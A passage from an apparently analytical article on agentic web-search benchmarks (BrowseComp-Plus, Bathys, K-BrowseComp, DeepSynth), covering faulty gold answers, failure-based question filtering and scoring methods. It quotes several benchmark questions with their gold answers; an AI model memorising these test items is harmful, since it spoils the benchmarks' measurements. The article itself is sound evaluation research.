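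The questions with several answers show where uniqueness can fail. The opium question identifies a writer, Barbara Hodgson, through a library's purchase of her collection, which two donors with the same surname funded. It then asks for her book about a drug made from a flower, but she wrote two that fit. A long question about a video-game tournament leads to one player and then asks for his previous team, although he had played for several. In both cases the difficult clues identify one person, but the last and easiest step has more than one answer. The third question lists six facts about a scientist's papers on mushrooms, and two co-authors each match all six.

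These faults affect scores differently. A judge that accepts alternative names would mark a correct answer wrong only on the three questions with different answers, or 1.5% of the sample. A strict judge might also reject the alternative names, raising the share to 3%.

Ten faults in a sample of 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 9%. The method also misses a wrong gold answer when the model finds the right answer and supports every condition. Neither warning sign appears in that case, because the model never produced the gold answer and only one answer has full support. Also checking for fully supported answers that differ from the gold answer would catch these cases. The original BrowseComp probably has a higher fault rate, because BrowseComp-Plus had already removed some of the faults.

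The more conditions a question has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. The model split each BrowseComp-Plus question into about 13 conditions, compared with three or four for the other three benchmarks in the study. The 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions therefore contained about 2,600 conditions. Only about five of these, or 0.2%, were false or doubtful, but they affected 2% of the questions.

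A wrong answer to a BrowseComp question can meet most of the question's conditions, so a checker can't safely stop after the first few. In a small sample of wrong answers from Gemini-3-flash, the model labeled 81% of the conditions as supported, and human reviewers agreed with nearly all its labels.

### Misspellings and a second actor

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of the 1,266 original questions as having problems in the gold answer. The researchers found these problems while marking answers to the full set from two search agents they had trained.

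Two of the eight gold answers misspell a person's name. One has "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato, for example. Five more differ from another acceptable answer only in form. For instance, one shortens a building's name, and another is a title with different punctuation. The remaining question has a second correct answer.

That question asks for an actor born in the 1950s whose father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The actor went to a school founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985, and had two children as of 2023. The gold answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor. The American actor Matthew Modine fits too, because "school" could mean the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, which he attended and which opened in 1949.

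The loose word "school" allowed Modine as an answer, but the question was already vulnerable to extra answers because all its clues are ranges or common facts, none unusual enough to identify anyone. Suppose that of 10,000 actors born in the 1950s, half meet the condition on the father's birth, a third of those meet the condition on his marriage, an eighth of those meet the conditions on their own marriage and children, and a tenth of those meet the condition on school. About 20 actors would remain. These fractions are invented, but they show that several vague conditions can still leave many candidates. The question about the fictional character is safer because few backstories involve selfless ascetics.

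The Bathys team accepted all the alternative answers, including Modine. The eight questions together are worth 0.6 percentage points. This is far below FineVerify's 5%, but the figures measure different things. The Bathys team reported problems they noticed during marking, while FineVerify's researchers searched for faults and also counted false clues that don't affect the gold answer.

### What a score above 90% means

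A few faulty questions hardly mattered when BrowseComp was released, because OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 51.5% and most models did much worse. Zhao and colleagues found that the major model families' scores rose from about 30% in August 2025 to over 90% by May 2026. They think human writers had reached a limit on how hard they could make questions, which is the argument behind LoHoSearch.

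Scores have risen little since. OpenAI reported 91.5% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model. At the end of October, this was still the highest single-agent score on Steel.dev's leaderboard of 104 systems. Teams of agents have scored slightly higher.

| Model | Reported | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% | |
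| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% |

To see what faulty questions do to such scores, suppose that a share *e* of the questions have faults that keep a correct answer from matching the gold answer. An agent answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly and happens to match the gold answer on a share *g* of the faulty ones. Its score is then

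*s* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*.

If *g* is zero, the highest possible score is 1 − *e*, and the agent's accuracy on sound questions is *s* / (1 − *e*).

| Faulty questions (*e*) | Accuracy behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.4% | Accuracy behind GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% | Share of GPT-6 Astra's misses due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 24% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 59% |

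For a model that scores 30%, the same 5% of faulty questions would explain only 7% of the misses. The 5% row is probably too pessimistic for BrowseComp-Plus, since an agent can still match the gold answer on many of the questions that FineVerify's researchers flagged. The rate is harder to guess for the original set, which is less clean. Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3% on it, so at most 6.7% of its questions can be faulty in this way if the agents matched none of the faulty gold answers.

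Faults that lower every score equally don't change the ranking, but faults can change it when models differ in *g*. At a 5% fault rate, BrowseComp would have about 63 faulty questions. A model that matched the gold answers on 30% of them would get about 13 more questions marked correct than a model that matched 10%. That would raise its score by one percentage point, which is about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could gain this advantage if it happened to prefer the same answer as the question writer when two were valid, or if it had seen leaked gold answers.

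Chance also matters when gaps are this small. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is 0.7 points, or about nine questions. If two equally good models got different results on 80 questions, chance alone would typically put one of them about nine ahead. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested Claude Opus 5 with several search services in August 2026. The best result was 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%. That range includes every single-agent score in the table of models except GPT-6 Astra's.

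The teams also don't run their agents in the same way. According to Steel.dev, Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when it could compress its earlier work and 90.4% when it couldn't. Qwen3.5-397B, an older model, scored 78.6% or 69.0% depending on how it handled a full memory. Marking can matter too, because accepting the eight alternative answers in the Bathys review could raise a score by almost as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5. BrowseComp can't reliably rank models that are a point apart, but it can still show that a model at 91% is better at searching than one at 80% if the two had similar tools and budgets.

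As scores have risen, faulty questions may also have come to make up a larger share of those that models still miss. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 questions. If 5% of the benchmark is faulty and the model matched none of those gold answers, 63 of its misses are due to faulty questions. A harder test built from the questions that the best models still fail would then consist mostly of faulty ones. Rechecking those questions first would take only about 43 hours at the BrowseComp-Plus students' pace, plus any time spent looking for second answers.

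## K-BrowseComp: the same task given to human and AI question writers

K-BrowseComp is a benchmark of 400 questions about Korea that Lee and colleagues released in June 2026. People wrote 300 of the questions, and an AI agent wrote the other 100 in the same format. The agent kept a question only if two particular models failed to answer it. The AI-written set therefore also shows what kind of question results from selecting for model failure.

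### The human writers' rules

Seventeen people wrote the first set. Some also wrote the paper, and the others responded to a social media post and earned about $60 to $70 for every 10 to 15 questions. A batch that size took roughly four hours, or 16 to 24 minutes per question. Each GAIA question took about two hours, though that included checking.

A multi-hop question needed at least four steps, and a parallel-constraint question at least four independent conditions. The evidence had to be text on public web pages, which ruled out sites that require a login or payment and anything a solver would have to download, such as a PDF or a spreadsheet. The answer had to be short, unique and unlikely to change, and a question about something that does change had to include a date. Writers also had to avoid answers that have a page of their own, such as an encyclopedia article, because a solver might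 find that page directly through a search and skip the earlier steps.

The rules banned using language models to write or revise questions. But Lee and colleagues encouraged the writers to test their drafts on models with web access to see whether they were hard enough, so model failures had some influence on this set too.

One multi-hop question starts from a poem in question 29 of the Korean section of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. It asks for the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that the poet published during his lifetime. The solver can use the exam paper to identify the poet, Lee Su-ik, and a list of his books to find the collection, whose title means "I Heard Love for the First Time". An online bookshop gives the table of contents, where the thirteenth entry is "Flowers Rising Upward". The solver can't skip ahead because the multi-hop question doesn't include the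 poet's name or the book's title. However, "tenth" could be ambiguous, because a list that includes volumes of selected poems could put a different book in tenth place.

One of the parallel-constraint questions asks for a song that is the fourth track on an album from 2025, has a title of five Korean characters, and contains the word *gwaenchana* ("it's okay") seven times in its lyrics. The gold answer is "Convenience Store Girl". Anyone can check in a few minutes that a given song meets these conditions, but ruling out every other song would mean checking the fourth track of every album from 2025, which is impossible. The word count is also a little uncertain, because *gwaenchana* is the beginning of a more polite form of the word, and a lyrics site may not write out every repeat of a chorus.

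With each question, the writers submitted the gold answer, the URLs of their sources and what a solver should find along the way. The authors used these to retrace every question, and sent it back if a page was missing or didn't support the answer. Whenever a test model gave a definite answer other than the gold answer, they checked by hand whether it also fit the question. If it plausibly did, they revised or dropped the question.

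This method finds rival answers with little effort, but only those that a model happens to come up with. For the song question, a model would have to find a second obscure song that fits, which is probably no easier than finding the first.

### How the agent wrote its questions

Lee and colleagues first studied how models failed the human-written questions and sorted the failures into nine types. A writer can't design a question around one of these types, attempts that end without a usable answer, so the agent had to aim each question at one of the other eight. The table shows how many of the 100 finished questions led to each type of failure; some led to more than one.

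| How the model fails | AI-written questions |
|---|---|
| Misreads a table, list or database | 59 |
| Loses track of the conditions | 21 |
| Can't reach evidence behind a difficult page structure | 14 |
| Loses the connection between sources | 13 |
| Makes a mistake in counting, comparing or working with dates | 13 |
| Misses a rare name or variant spelling | 8 |
| Chooses the wrong search result or candidate | 6 |
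| Starts with an unhelpful search | 1 |

One model lost track of the conditions in a human-written question about a K-pop group. The group had to meet conditions on its members' nationality, its albums and its history in competitions before its debut. The correct answer was Ladies' Code. The model searched for each clue separately, never combined the results, and answered with the group Winner, which doesn't meet the condition on albums.

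The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. For each question it received a seed page, a Korean web page related to the sources of the human-written questions. It chose a detail on the page as the gold answer and worked backwards to a question, leaving out the page's address and the name that would most easily identify it. The draft then went through three filters:

1. For searchability, the agent ran several searches. If the gold answer appeared in the results, it rewrote the question around a less visible detail.
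2. For well-formedness, a model received the question together with the full seed page and had to find the gold answer.
3. For difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash tried to answer using web search, without being given the page. Both had to fail, and "I don't know" counted as a failure. The agent also had to attribute each failure to one of the eight types.

The agent revised any question that failed a filter, for up to four rounds. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed, including 55 in the first round and 32 in the second. For most of the 168 rejected questions, the gold answer came up directly in a search. At least one of the two models could solve 66 of the rejected questions.

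When Lee and colleagues simply told the agent to write hard questions, the questions were either ill-defined or easy enough for leading models to answer. Showing it hard human-written examples, or giving it a type of failure to aim at, made the questions much better.

Many of the finished questions are hard because they ask for a minor detail. One asks for the file size that the Korea Polar Research Institute's online repository displays for a PDF attached to one of its records. The gold answer is 698.85 kB. A model reached the right part of the repository but reported 1.56 MB, the size of a nearby file.

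Another question identifies the baseball pitcher An Woo-jin from his 2022 statistics, then asks on which date in 2026 opposing batters had their highest average against him. The gold answer is May 8. But the benchmark came out in June and the Korean season runs into the autumn, so unless the question sets a cut-off date, one worse game later in the season would change the answer. The human writers had a rule against answers that could change, and a reviewer to enforce it. In the paper and its appendices, Lee and colleagues describe no human review of the AI-written questions.

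### Why the seed page can't show that an answer is unique

The well-formedness filter is the only one of the three that tests whether the gold answer is right. A question passes if a model given the seed page can pick out the gold answer. This catches questions with no answer on the page, and probably most of those with two answers there. It can't catch a second answer elsewhere, because the model sees only the seed page.

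Suppose the seed page lists the lighthouses in Port Ansel's county, and the question asks which lighthouse opened in 1871 and closed in 1920. Only one on the list fits, so the question passes. If a lighthouse in the next county had the same dates, it would be an equally good answer, and an agent searching the web might find it first. The agent writing the question makes a second correct answer more likely when it leaves out the county's name, as its instructions require. The solver already has the right county's page and doesn't need the name, so the filter can't detect that the question is too vague.

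The difficulty filter can then accept a question because of this fault. If Gemini 3 Flash answers with the lighthouse in the next county, its answer doesn't match the gold answer and counts as a failure. The same happens if it gives no single answer because two lighthouses fit. A definite answer that differed from the gold answer led to a check by hand in the human-written set, but helped the question qualify in the AI-written set.

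The requirement to explain each failure offers some protection, because the agent has to look at what the models answered. But the agent wrote the question and knows the gold answer, so it may well label another valid answer as a wrong candidate. Having people check instead would have taken little work, since two models and 100 finished questions gave at most 200 final responses to read, and fewer after setting aside those with no answer.

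For *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), people wrote questions in 13 languages, and a second person checked each question to see whether anything besides the intended answer met its conditions. If something else did, the checker asked the writer to add what the team calls a fingerprint, a clue that is useless for searching but settles which item the question means. For example, if several books fit, the writer might add that the right one has exactly 13 illustrations of cats. No search engine will find the book from that clue, but a solver with the book open can count the illustrations.

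### Scores on the two sets

Lee and colleagues converted all 400 questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trained a simple classifier to tell from these whether a human or an AI wrote each question. It reached an AUC of 0.89, which means that given one random question from each set, it scores the AI-written one higher 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.79, since the AI-written questions average 248 characters and the human-written ones 174. Topic alone gave 0.78. Whether a question was multi-hop or parallel-constraint didn't help, because both sets contain nearly the same mix of the two types.

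The scores on the two sets are hard to compare because the topics differ. Entertainment and media account for 36% of the human-written questions but only 9% of the AI-written ones, while science, technology and academia account for 7% and 33%. In the human-written set, GPT-5.5 answered 51% of the entertainment questions correctly and only 25% of the science ones. The middle column below is a rough estimate of what each model would have scored on human-written questions if these two topics had the same shares as in the AI-written set and the other topics kept their original proportions.

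| Model | Human-written | Human-written, adjusted for topic | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| K-EXAONE | 10% | 9% | 13% |

The change of topic explains nearly all of the drop for DeepSeek and Gemma. Three of the weaker models did slightly better on the AI-written questions than estimated, though differences this small could be chance. But GPT-5.5 scored 13 points below its estimate. One possible reason is that it may share some weaknesses with GPT-5.4-mini, which comes from the same company and was one of the two models used to filter the AI-written questions. Questions were kept only if both models failed them. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the estimate depends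 heavily on 20 human-written science questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a relative of the other filter model, shows no such drop, but its scores are so low that they could not have fallen much.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 31% on the human-written questions. It has no score on the AI-written ones because they were included only if it failed them.

All these scores also depend on a tight limit of ten searches per question. In the LoHoSearch tests, one model averaged 35 tool calls per correct answer on BrowseComp. GPT-5.5's wrong attempts on the human-written Korean questions used 9.2 searches on average, so it was often close to the limit when it failed. When Lee and colleagues doubled the limit on a sample of 100 questions, K-EXAONE's score rose from 12% to 16%, while Gemma's fell from 29% to 28%. They didn't test the higher limit with a strong model, so it is unclear how much of the gap between K-BrowseComp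 and BrowseComp, where GPT-5.5 has a reported score of 84%, comes from the limit.

### Half an hour with a search engine

Lee and colleagues divided 30 questions from each set among four native Korean speakers. Each question went to one person, who had 30 minutes and could use any search engine but no language model.

| Correct answers | Human-written (30) | AI-written (30) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 8 |
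| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 11 |

People did better on the AI-written questions (8 against 1), and GPT-5.5 did better on the human-written ones (15 against 11). If the two sets were equally hard for people, a gap as large as theirs would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5's gap could easily be chance. Individual skill may also have affected the human result, because there were only four participants, and one good searcher with more than their share of AI-written questions could have produced several of the eight.

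The pattern still makes sense given how the agent worked. It looked for questions that models fail, and most of those it found depend on reading a table, list or database correctly, which people do well once they have the page open. The agent also built each question from a single page, so a person who guesses the right website may have little left to do. In a human-written question with four steps, a person who finds the first page still has three steps left.

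Time was the main obstacle for people. They ran out of it on 44 of the 60 questions, after searching for a total of 22 hours on those questions. They answered the other 16 and got 9 right. GPT-5.5 answered 50 of the same 60 questions and got 26 right, so it gave many more answers than people did, and its answers were about as reliable.

The one success in 30 therefore doesn't show that the human-written questions are faulty. In the *LiveBrowseComp* test, people solved about 30% of BrowseComp questions even with two hours or more for each. Aji and colleagues gave 30 of their own questions to native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, who solved 15 even though they could give up only after an hour.

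Aji and colleagues also found that people and models often solve different questions. Their best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 13 of the same 30 questions, but only 8 of those were among the 15 that people solved. The expected overlap would be 6.5 if the two were unrelated, so knowing that a person could solve a question revealed little about whether the model could.

Some benchmarks instead filter for difficulty by testing questions on people. *LiveBrowseComp* drops any question that at least one of three people solves within 30 minutes. This rule would remove at least 8 of the 30 AI-written Korean questions, but perhaps only a few of the human-written ones.

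The eight successes are also the only human evidence that any of the AI-written gold answers are right. In each case, a person who had never seen the gold answer found it by searching the web. A solver who is given the seed page can't provide this kind of confirmation, and the other 22 questions in the sample and the 70 outside it don't have it.

### What a failure filter keeps

Because models rarely match a wrong gold answer, a difficulty filter raises the share of faulty questions. To see by how much, suppose that a share *e* of the candidates are faulty and always survive, and that the filter models solve a share *r* of the sound ones. The faulty share of the questions that remain is then

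*e*′ = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)).

| Sound questions the filter models solve (*r*) | Faulty share afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

K-BrowseComp's filter is probably close to the case in the first row. The two models could solve 66 of the rejected questions and failed the 100 that remained, which suggests that *r* is about 40%. *r* is low because neither was a leading model. The filtering alone would therefore have made the AI-written set only slightly worse.

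Rewriting a question is riskier than discarding it, because a revision can make the models fail by making the question ambiguous rather than harder. The agent revised 45 of the 100 finished questions at least once, and each revision was another chance for this to happen. The well-formedness filter reduces this risk only for ambiguity that shows up on the seed page.

Stronger filter models bring a benchmark closer to the last row, and results from physics suggest this happens in practice. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 502 questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 250 of them, and the audit attributed 143 of those failures (57%) to errors in the benchmarks. In one set of 100 questions, the model failed only 22, and 18 of those questions were faulty.

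The worst results came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The audit's figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of the 202 physics questions examined, and that 86 of those 98 were faulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had already discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right. Physics problems differ from browsing questions in many ways, but in both cases, selecting questions that models fail raises the share of faulty ones.

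Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four older language tests with each of 18 models. Filtering with stronger models left harder questions. On one test, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. But the ranking of the models depended on which one had done the filtering, and a model usually fell several places on a test it had filtered itself.

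For two of the tests, Phang and colleagues also knew how much five human annotators had agreed on each answer. The stronger the filter model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. These were small models choosing among fixed answers, so the effects may differ in size for web browsing, though the reasons for them probably still apply.

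A benchmark can still use models' failures to set difficulty if it checks separately that the answers are correct. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean set of exam questions with images, started from 68,214 questions that people had already verified against official sources. It then removed duplicates and every question that any of four models could answer, which left 3,466. Verifying before filtering is about the right order, but a filter that keeps so few questions needs a starting set with very few wrong answers. If only 1% of the original questions had wrong answers and all of them passed the filter, they would make up about 20% of the final set.

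Question writers can also use models' failures to find faulty questions. For the training questions in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers compared a strong model with a weak one and dropped questions on which the weak model did better, because this often means that the gold answer is plausible but wrong. A question that neither model ever solves would still pass, so they added another check. They collected answers that recurred across repeated attempts, and a model compared each with the gold answer. If the model preferred the alternative or found that both fit, they dropped the question. This automates a check that Lee and colleagues did by hand for the human-written questions and omitted for the AI-written ones.

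*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a question set from a workshop, took a simpler approach and sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review.

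## DeepSynth: starting from data sources and a hypothesis

DeepSynth is a benchmark of 120 questions whose answers aren't meant to be on any web page. Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, asked their writers to start from official data, form a hypothesis about what the data might show, do the analysis, and only then write a question with the result as its gold answer. In answer-first construction, the writer instead picks a fact already on a web page, so an agent that finds the page has found the answer.

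Questions written this way don't need vague clues, because an agent can be told exactly what to calculate and still need hours to do it. But their answers aren't much easier to check than to find. To check a proposed correlation of −0.67, someone has to collect the data and calculate it again.

### From 223 sources to 120 questions

Sixteen people, 13 of them with doctorates, wrote the questions. They proposed 223 data sources in seven fields, including finance, education and transport. The team rejected sources that were unofficial, required a login or contradicted other sources it had verified.

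The writers then formed one or two hypotheses for each source. One hypothesis was that air quality and pneumonia deaths are linearly related across UK regions. A hypothesis gives the writer something to calculate that may not have been published, whereas a writer who only browses the data will tend to pick out single figures. The team relied partly on judgment to drop sources that led to nothing useful.

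Next, the writers analyzed the data to see whether it supported the hypothesis and whether they could get a question with a checkable answer from it. Finally, they wrote the question and submitted it with the gold answer, the links, the solution steps and any code they used. They also saved a copy of the data.

| Stage | Left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Writers propose data sources | 223 sources |
| Writers form hypotheses, and the team drops unsuitable sources | 155 sources |
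| Writers analyze the data | 130 sources |
| A second person answers each question | 120 questions |

Each question took about 5.5 hours, or 660 hours for the finished set, not counting the second person's time. GAIA's questions and WebAggregator's test questions took less time, even including checking.

On average, a question requires 4.2 web pages and 7.5 steps. Paul and colleagues estimate that 45% of the questions involve reading various types of file and 43% involve running code. Official statistics often come as spreadsheets, which K-BrowseComp's rules excluded.

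### The Singapore question

In one example, a travel agency in Singapore asks which countries outside ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, had recovered by 2023 to at least 95% of the visitors they sent to Singapore in 2019. It also asks whether those visitors came mainly for business or tourism. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Country | In ASEAN? | Visitors, 2019 | Visitors, 2023 | Ratio | Business, 2023 | Tourism, 2023 |
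|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 500,000 | 490,000 | 98% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| B | No | 400,000 | 388,000 | 97% | 90,000 | 210,000 |
| C | No | 250,000 | 235,000 | 94% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| D | No | 80,000 | 84,000 | 105% | 41,000 | 30,000 |

The agent first filters out country A, using a list of ASEAN members that probably comes from a different website. It then divides each 2023 figure by the 2019 figure and compares the ratio with 95%, which removes C. For B and D, it compares the two reasons for travel. The answer is B for tourism and D for business.

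The arithmetic is easy, but small changes in the data can change the answer. If the statistics office later revised C's 2023 figure upwards by about 1%, C would join the list. The set of "non-ASEAN countries" also changed when Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025. And if Singapore's tourism board published its own table of recovery rates, most of the answer could simply be looked up.

Paul and colleagues label each question with the operations it needs. Counting and comparing make up 34% of the labels, detecting trends 21%, ranking 20% and averaging 11%. Correlation and spotting anomalies make up 7% each. Filtering makes up 0.6%, although the Singapore question requires filtering twice, so the labels probably record only the main operations.

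### When a second person answers independently

A second annotator answered every question independently, and the team kept only the questions that both annotators answered identically. If each of the 130 remaining sources produced one question, this removed ten, or about 8%.

This is a stronger test than the BrowseComp-Plus students' check, which started from the gold answer. A person who starts from the question can misread it, find a rival answer or notice that it can't be solved. Two people are also unlikely to agree by accident on four correlations to two decimal places, so if their answers match, they probably did the same calculation on the same data.

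Agreement between the two annotators doesn't show that their calculation was the only reasonable one. One question asks for the average annual change in Swiss rail freight from 2008 to 2024. Suppose a volume goes from 100 to 120 and then to 90. The yearly changes are +20% and −25%, which average −2.5%, but the steady yearly rate that takes 100 to 90 in two years is −5.1%. "Average annual change" is commonly used for either calculation. If both annotators happened to choose the same one, the question would pass, and an agent that chose the other would be marked wrong.

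The test also can't catch mistakes in the data if both annotators use the same source. If five of the 130 questions depended on a wrong official figure, both annotators would copy it and all five questions would pass. Their share of the set would rise from 3.8% to 4.2% as other questions were removed.

To reduce this risk, the instructions require writers to make sure that no other official source leads to a different answer. Some questions also name their source, such as one about which ASEAN countries' exports of telecommunication and computer services had a negative correlation with the region's total GDP, "according to ASEAN stats". Because the question specifies ASEAN's figures, the gold answer is right even if those figures are wrong. But ASEAN could still revise them. The writer's saved copy would then explain the gold answer, but an agent would see only the new figures.

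### Scoring an answer with several parts

Agents answer in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values. To illustrate the scoring, Paul and colleagues use a gold answer with three pairs: India 4.5, China 7.8 and U.S. 10.5. Suppose that an agent submits India 4.5, China 8.7, U.S. 10.5 and Japan 2.0. Precision is the share of submitted pairs that are right, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of gold pairs that the agent found, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

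*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 57%.

Exact match requires every pair to be right with nothing added, so this answer gets zero.

The comparison is literal, so an agent that writes "United States" instead of "U.S." gets no credit for that pair, even if the number is right. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found similar problems in other fields when they reviewed hard tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks. For instance, one programming test required log messages to use particular wording that the instructions never mentioned. They rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken.

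Paul and colleagues therefore also use an LLM judge, which accepts different names and small numerical errors. They describe the allowed error as roughly 1 to 5.5%, but their instructions to the judge give it in percentage *points*. If the correct answers are small percentages, the judge can accept almost anything within a margin of several points. In one of their examples, the judge gives full marks to an answer that lists 3.6 for India instead of 4.5, although 3.6 is 20% too low.

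The published scores also suggest that F1 is calculated by pooling the pairs from all questions, not by averaging over questions. On a public subset of 40 questions, GPT-5.2's precision of 18.45% and recall of 13.57% fit 19 correct pairs out of 103 submitted and 140 in the gold answers. Other models' scores also fit a total of 140 gold pairs. Pooling would give longer answers more weight. One DeepSynth question asks how many months of negative net migration New Zealand had in each year from 2001 to 2020, and its 20-pair answer would count 20 times as much as a one-pair answer.

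### Low scores and a fraction of a question

Paul and colleagues tested both models without tools and agents that could search, among other things. The table shows some of the scores, all out of 100.

| System | F1 | Exact match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 8.97 | 2.50 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 8.70 | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| smolagents with GPT-5 | 6.42 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 0 | 5.0 |
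| OWL with GPT-4.1 | 5.41 | 1.67 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |

Smolagents and OWL are open-source programs that give a model tools and manage its work. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 score, 8.97, and answered three of the 120 questions perfectly.

GPT-5.2-Pro's exact match of 6.25% would be 7.5 questions out of 120, which is impossible, but it is exactly five out of 80. DeepSynthesisTeam (2026) released the benchmark in two parts, 40 questions with public answers and 80 without, so the team may have tested this model only on the 80. The recall scores support this. GPT-5.2-Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1, both dated February 2026, have recall of 8.96% and 2.87%, which fit 25 and 8 correct pairs out of 279. If those 279 pairs cover 80 questions, each question has about 3.5 on average, the same as in the public 40.

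Paul and colleagues don't explain the figure, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The judge score of 6.67% would be eight out of 120, although judge scores can include part marks, so they don't have to equal a whole number of questions. On the 40 public questions, o3 and GPT-5.1 have exact-match scores of 1.25%, which is half a question, so some figures may be averages over several runs, or mistakes. If GPT-5.2-Pro did face a different set of questions, its 8.70 isn't directly comparable with o3-deep-research's 8.97.

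### Is the difficulty in planning, finding or calculating?

In another test, the researchers gave models the writer's steps for solving each question, but not the intermediate answers.

| System | F1 alone | F1 with steps | Exact match alone | Exact match with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.46 | 9.36 | 0 | 5.0 |
| smolagents with GPT-4.1 | 3.75 | 10.50 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 10.40 | 0 | 7.5 |
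| o3 | 3.29 | 12.87 | 0 | 7.5 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at planning. The steps clearly helped, but they may also have clarified the questions, for example by showing how the writer understood an ambiguous phrase such as "average annual change". Three of the four systems were plain models answering from memory, so they couldn't look up the figures, whatever plan they had. Even with the steps, every system got at least 90% of the questions wrong by exact match, so planning is only part of the problem.

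To see what else went wrong, two people who hadn't written questions examined 32 failures by OWL running GPT-4.1. Fifteen had navigation errors, where the agent didn't reach the right source, and 16 had synthesis errors, where it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. Four had no answer and four had technical problems. Some failures fell into more than one group. In one case the agent found the right website but couldn't operate its database, then tried to download the data from an address that didn't exist.

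This differs from BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question once it had the right documents. In DeepSynth, the work after the search seems about as large an obstacle as the search itself, at least for this agent.

A test of individual steps shows how much performance depends on tools. GPT-5.2 could search the web and often identified the right database, but it couldn't open some of the spreadsheets or read tables that a page builds as it loads. It scored only 4.1 on the first step of the 40 public questions, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, working without the web, scored about 10 and 11. All three models' scores fell almost to zero by the fifth step, yet they scored between 17 and 20 on the final answers, so they can't have reached most of those answers through the steps they reported.

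Final scores are also much higher in that test than in the ordinary one. On the same 40 questions, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 1.8 when it answered directly, and 18.5 when it reported every step and the scoring ignored differences in names and format. The two setups differ in more than one way, but the tenfold difference means a low DeepSynth score can't be read simply as a lack of ability.

Repeated attempts helped only when someone could recognize the correct answer. Smolagents with GPT-4.1 got at least one correct answer in five attempts on about a quarter of the public questions, according to the LLM judge, but the most common answer was correct on only 5%. An agent could check each candidate answer to a BrowseComp question against the question's clues, but DeepSynth questions don't provide clues that would allow this.

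Later agents have done much better. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported results on the 40 public questions for models run in two different programs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.492 and 0.461, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.398 and 0.454. In Paul and colleagues' ordinary test, where models answered directly, the best F1 on these questions was 15.6, or 0.156 on the same scale. Part of the rise may come from the marking, because the new version can use an LLM judge when the literal comparison fails. Better tools probably helped too, since these agents can work with files and run code. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, so its scores don't show the limit of what agents could do.

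DeepSynthesisTeam's *DeepSynth Leaderboard* ranks self-reported results on these same 40 questions. Another reason for caution is that the answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them online.

### Asking for every answer

DeepSynth questions require several linked values as an answer, while other benchmarks require a complete list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions in 17 fields. Unlike BrowseComp questions, most of them require the agent to decide for itself when it has found everything. One asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023.

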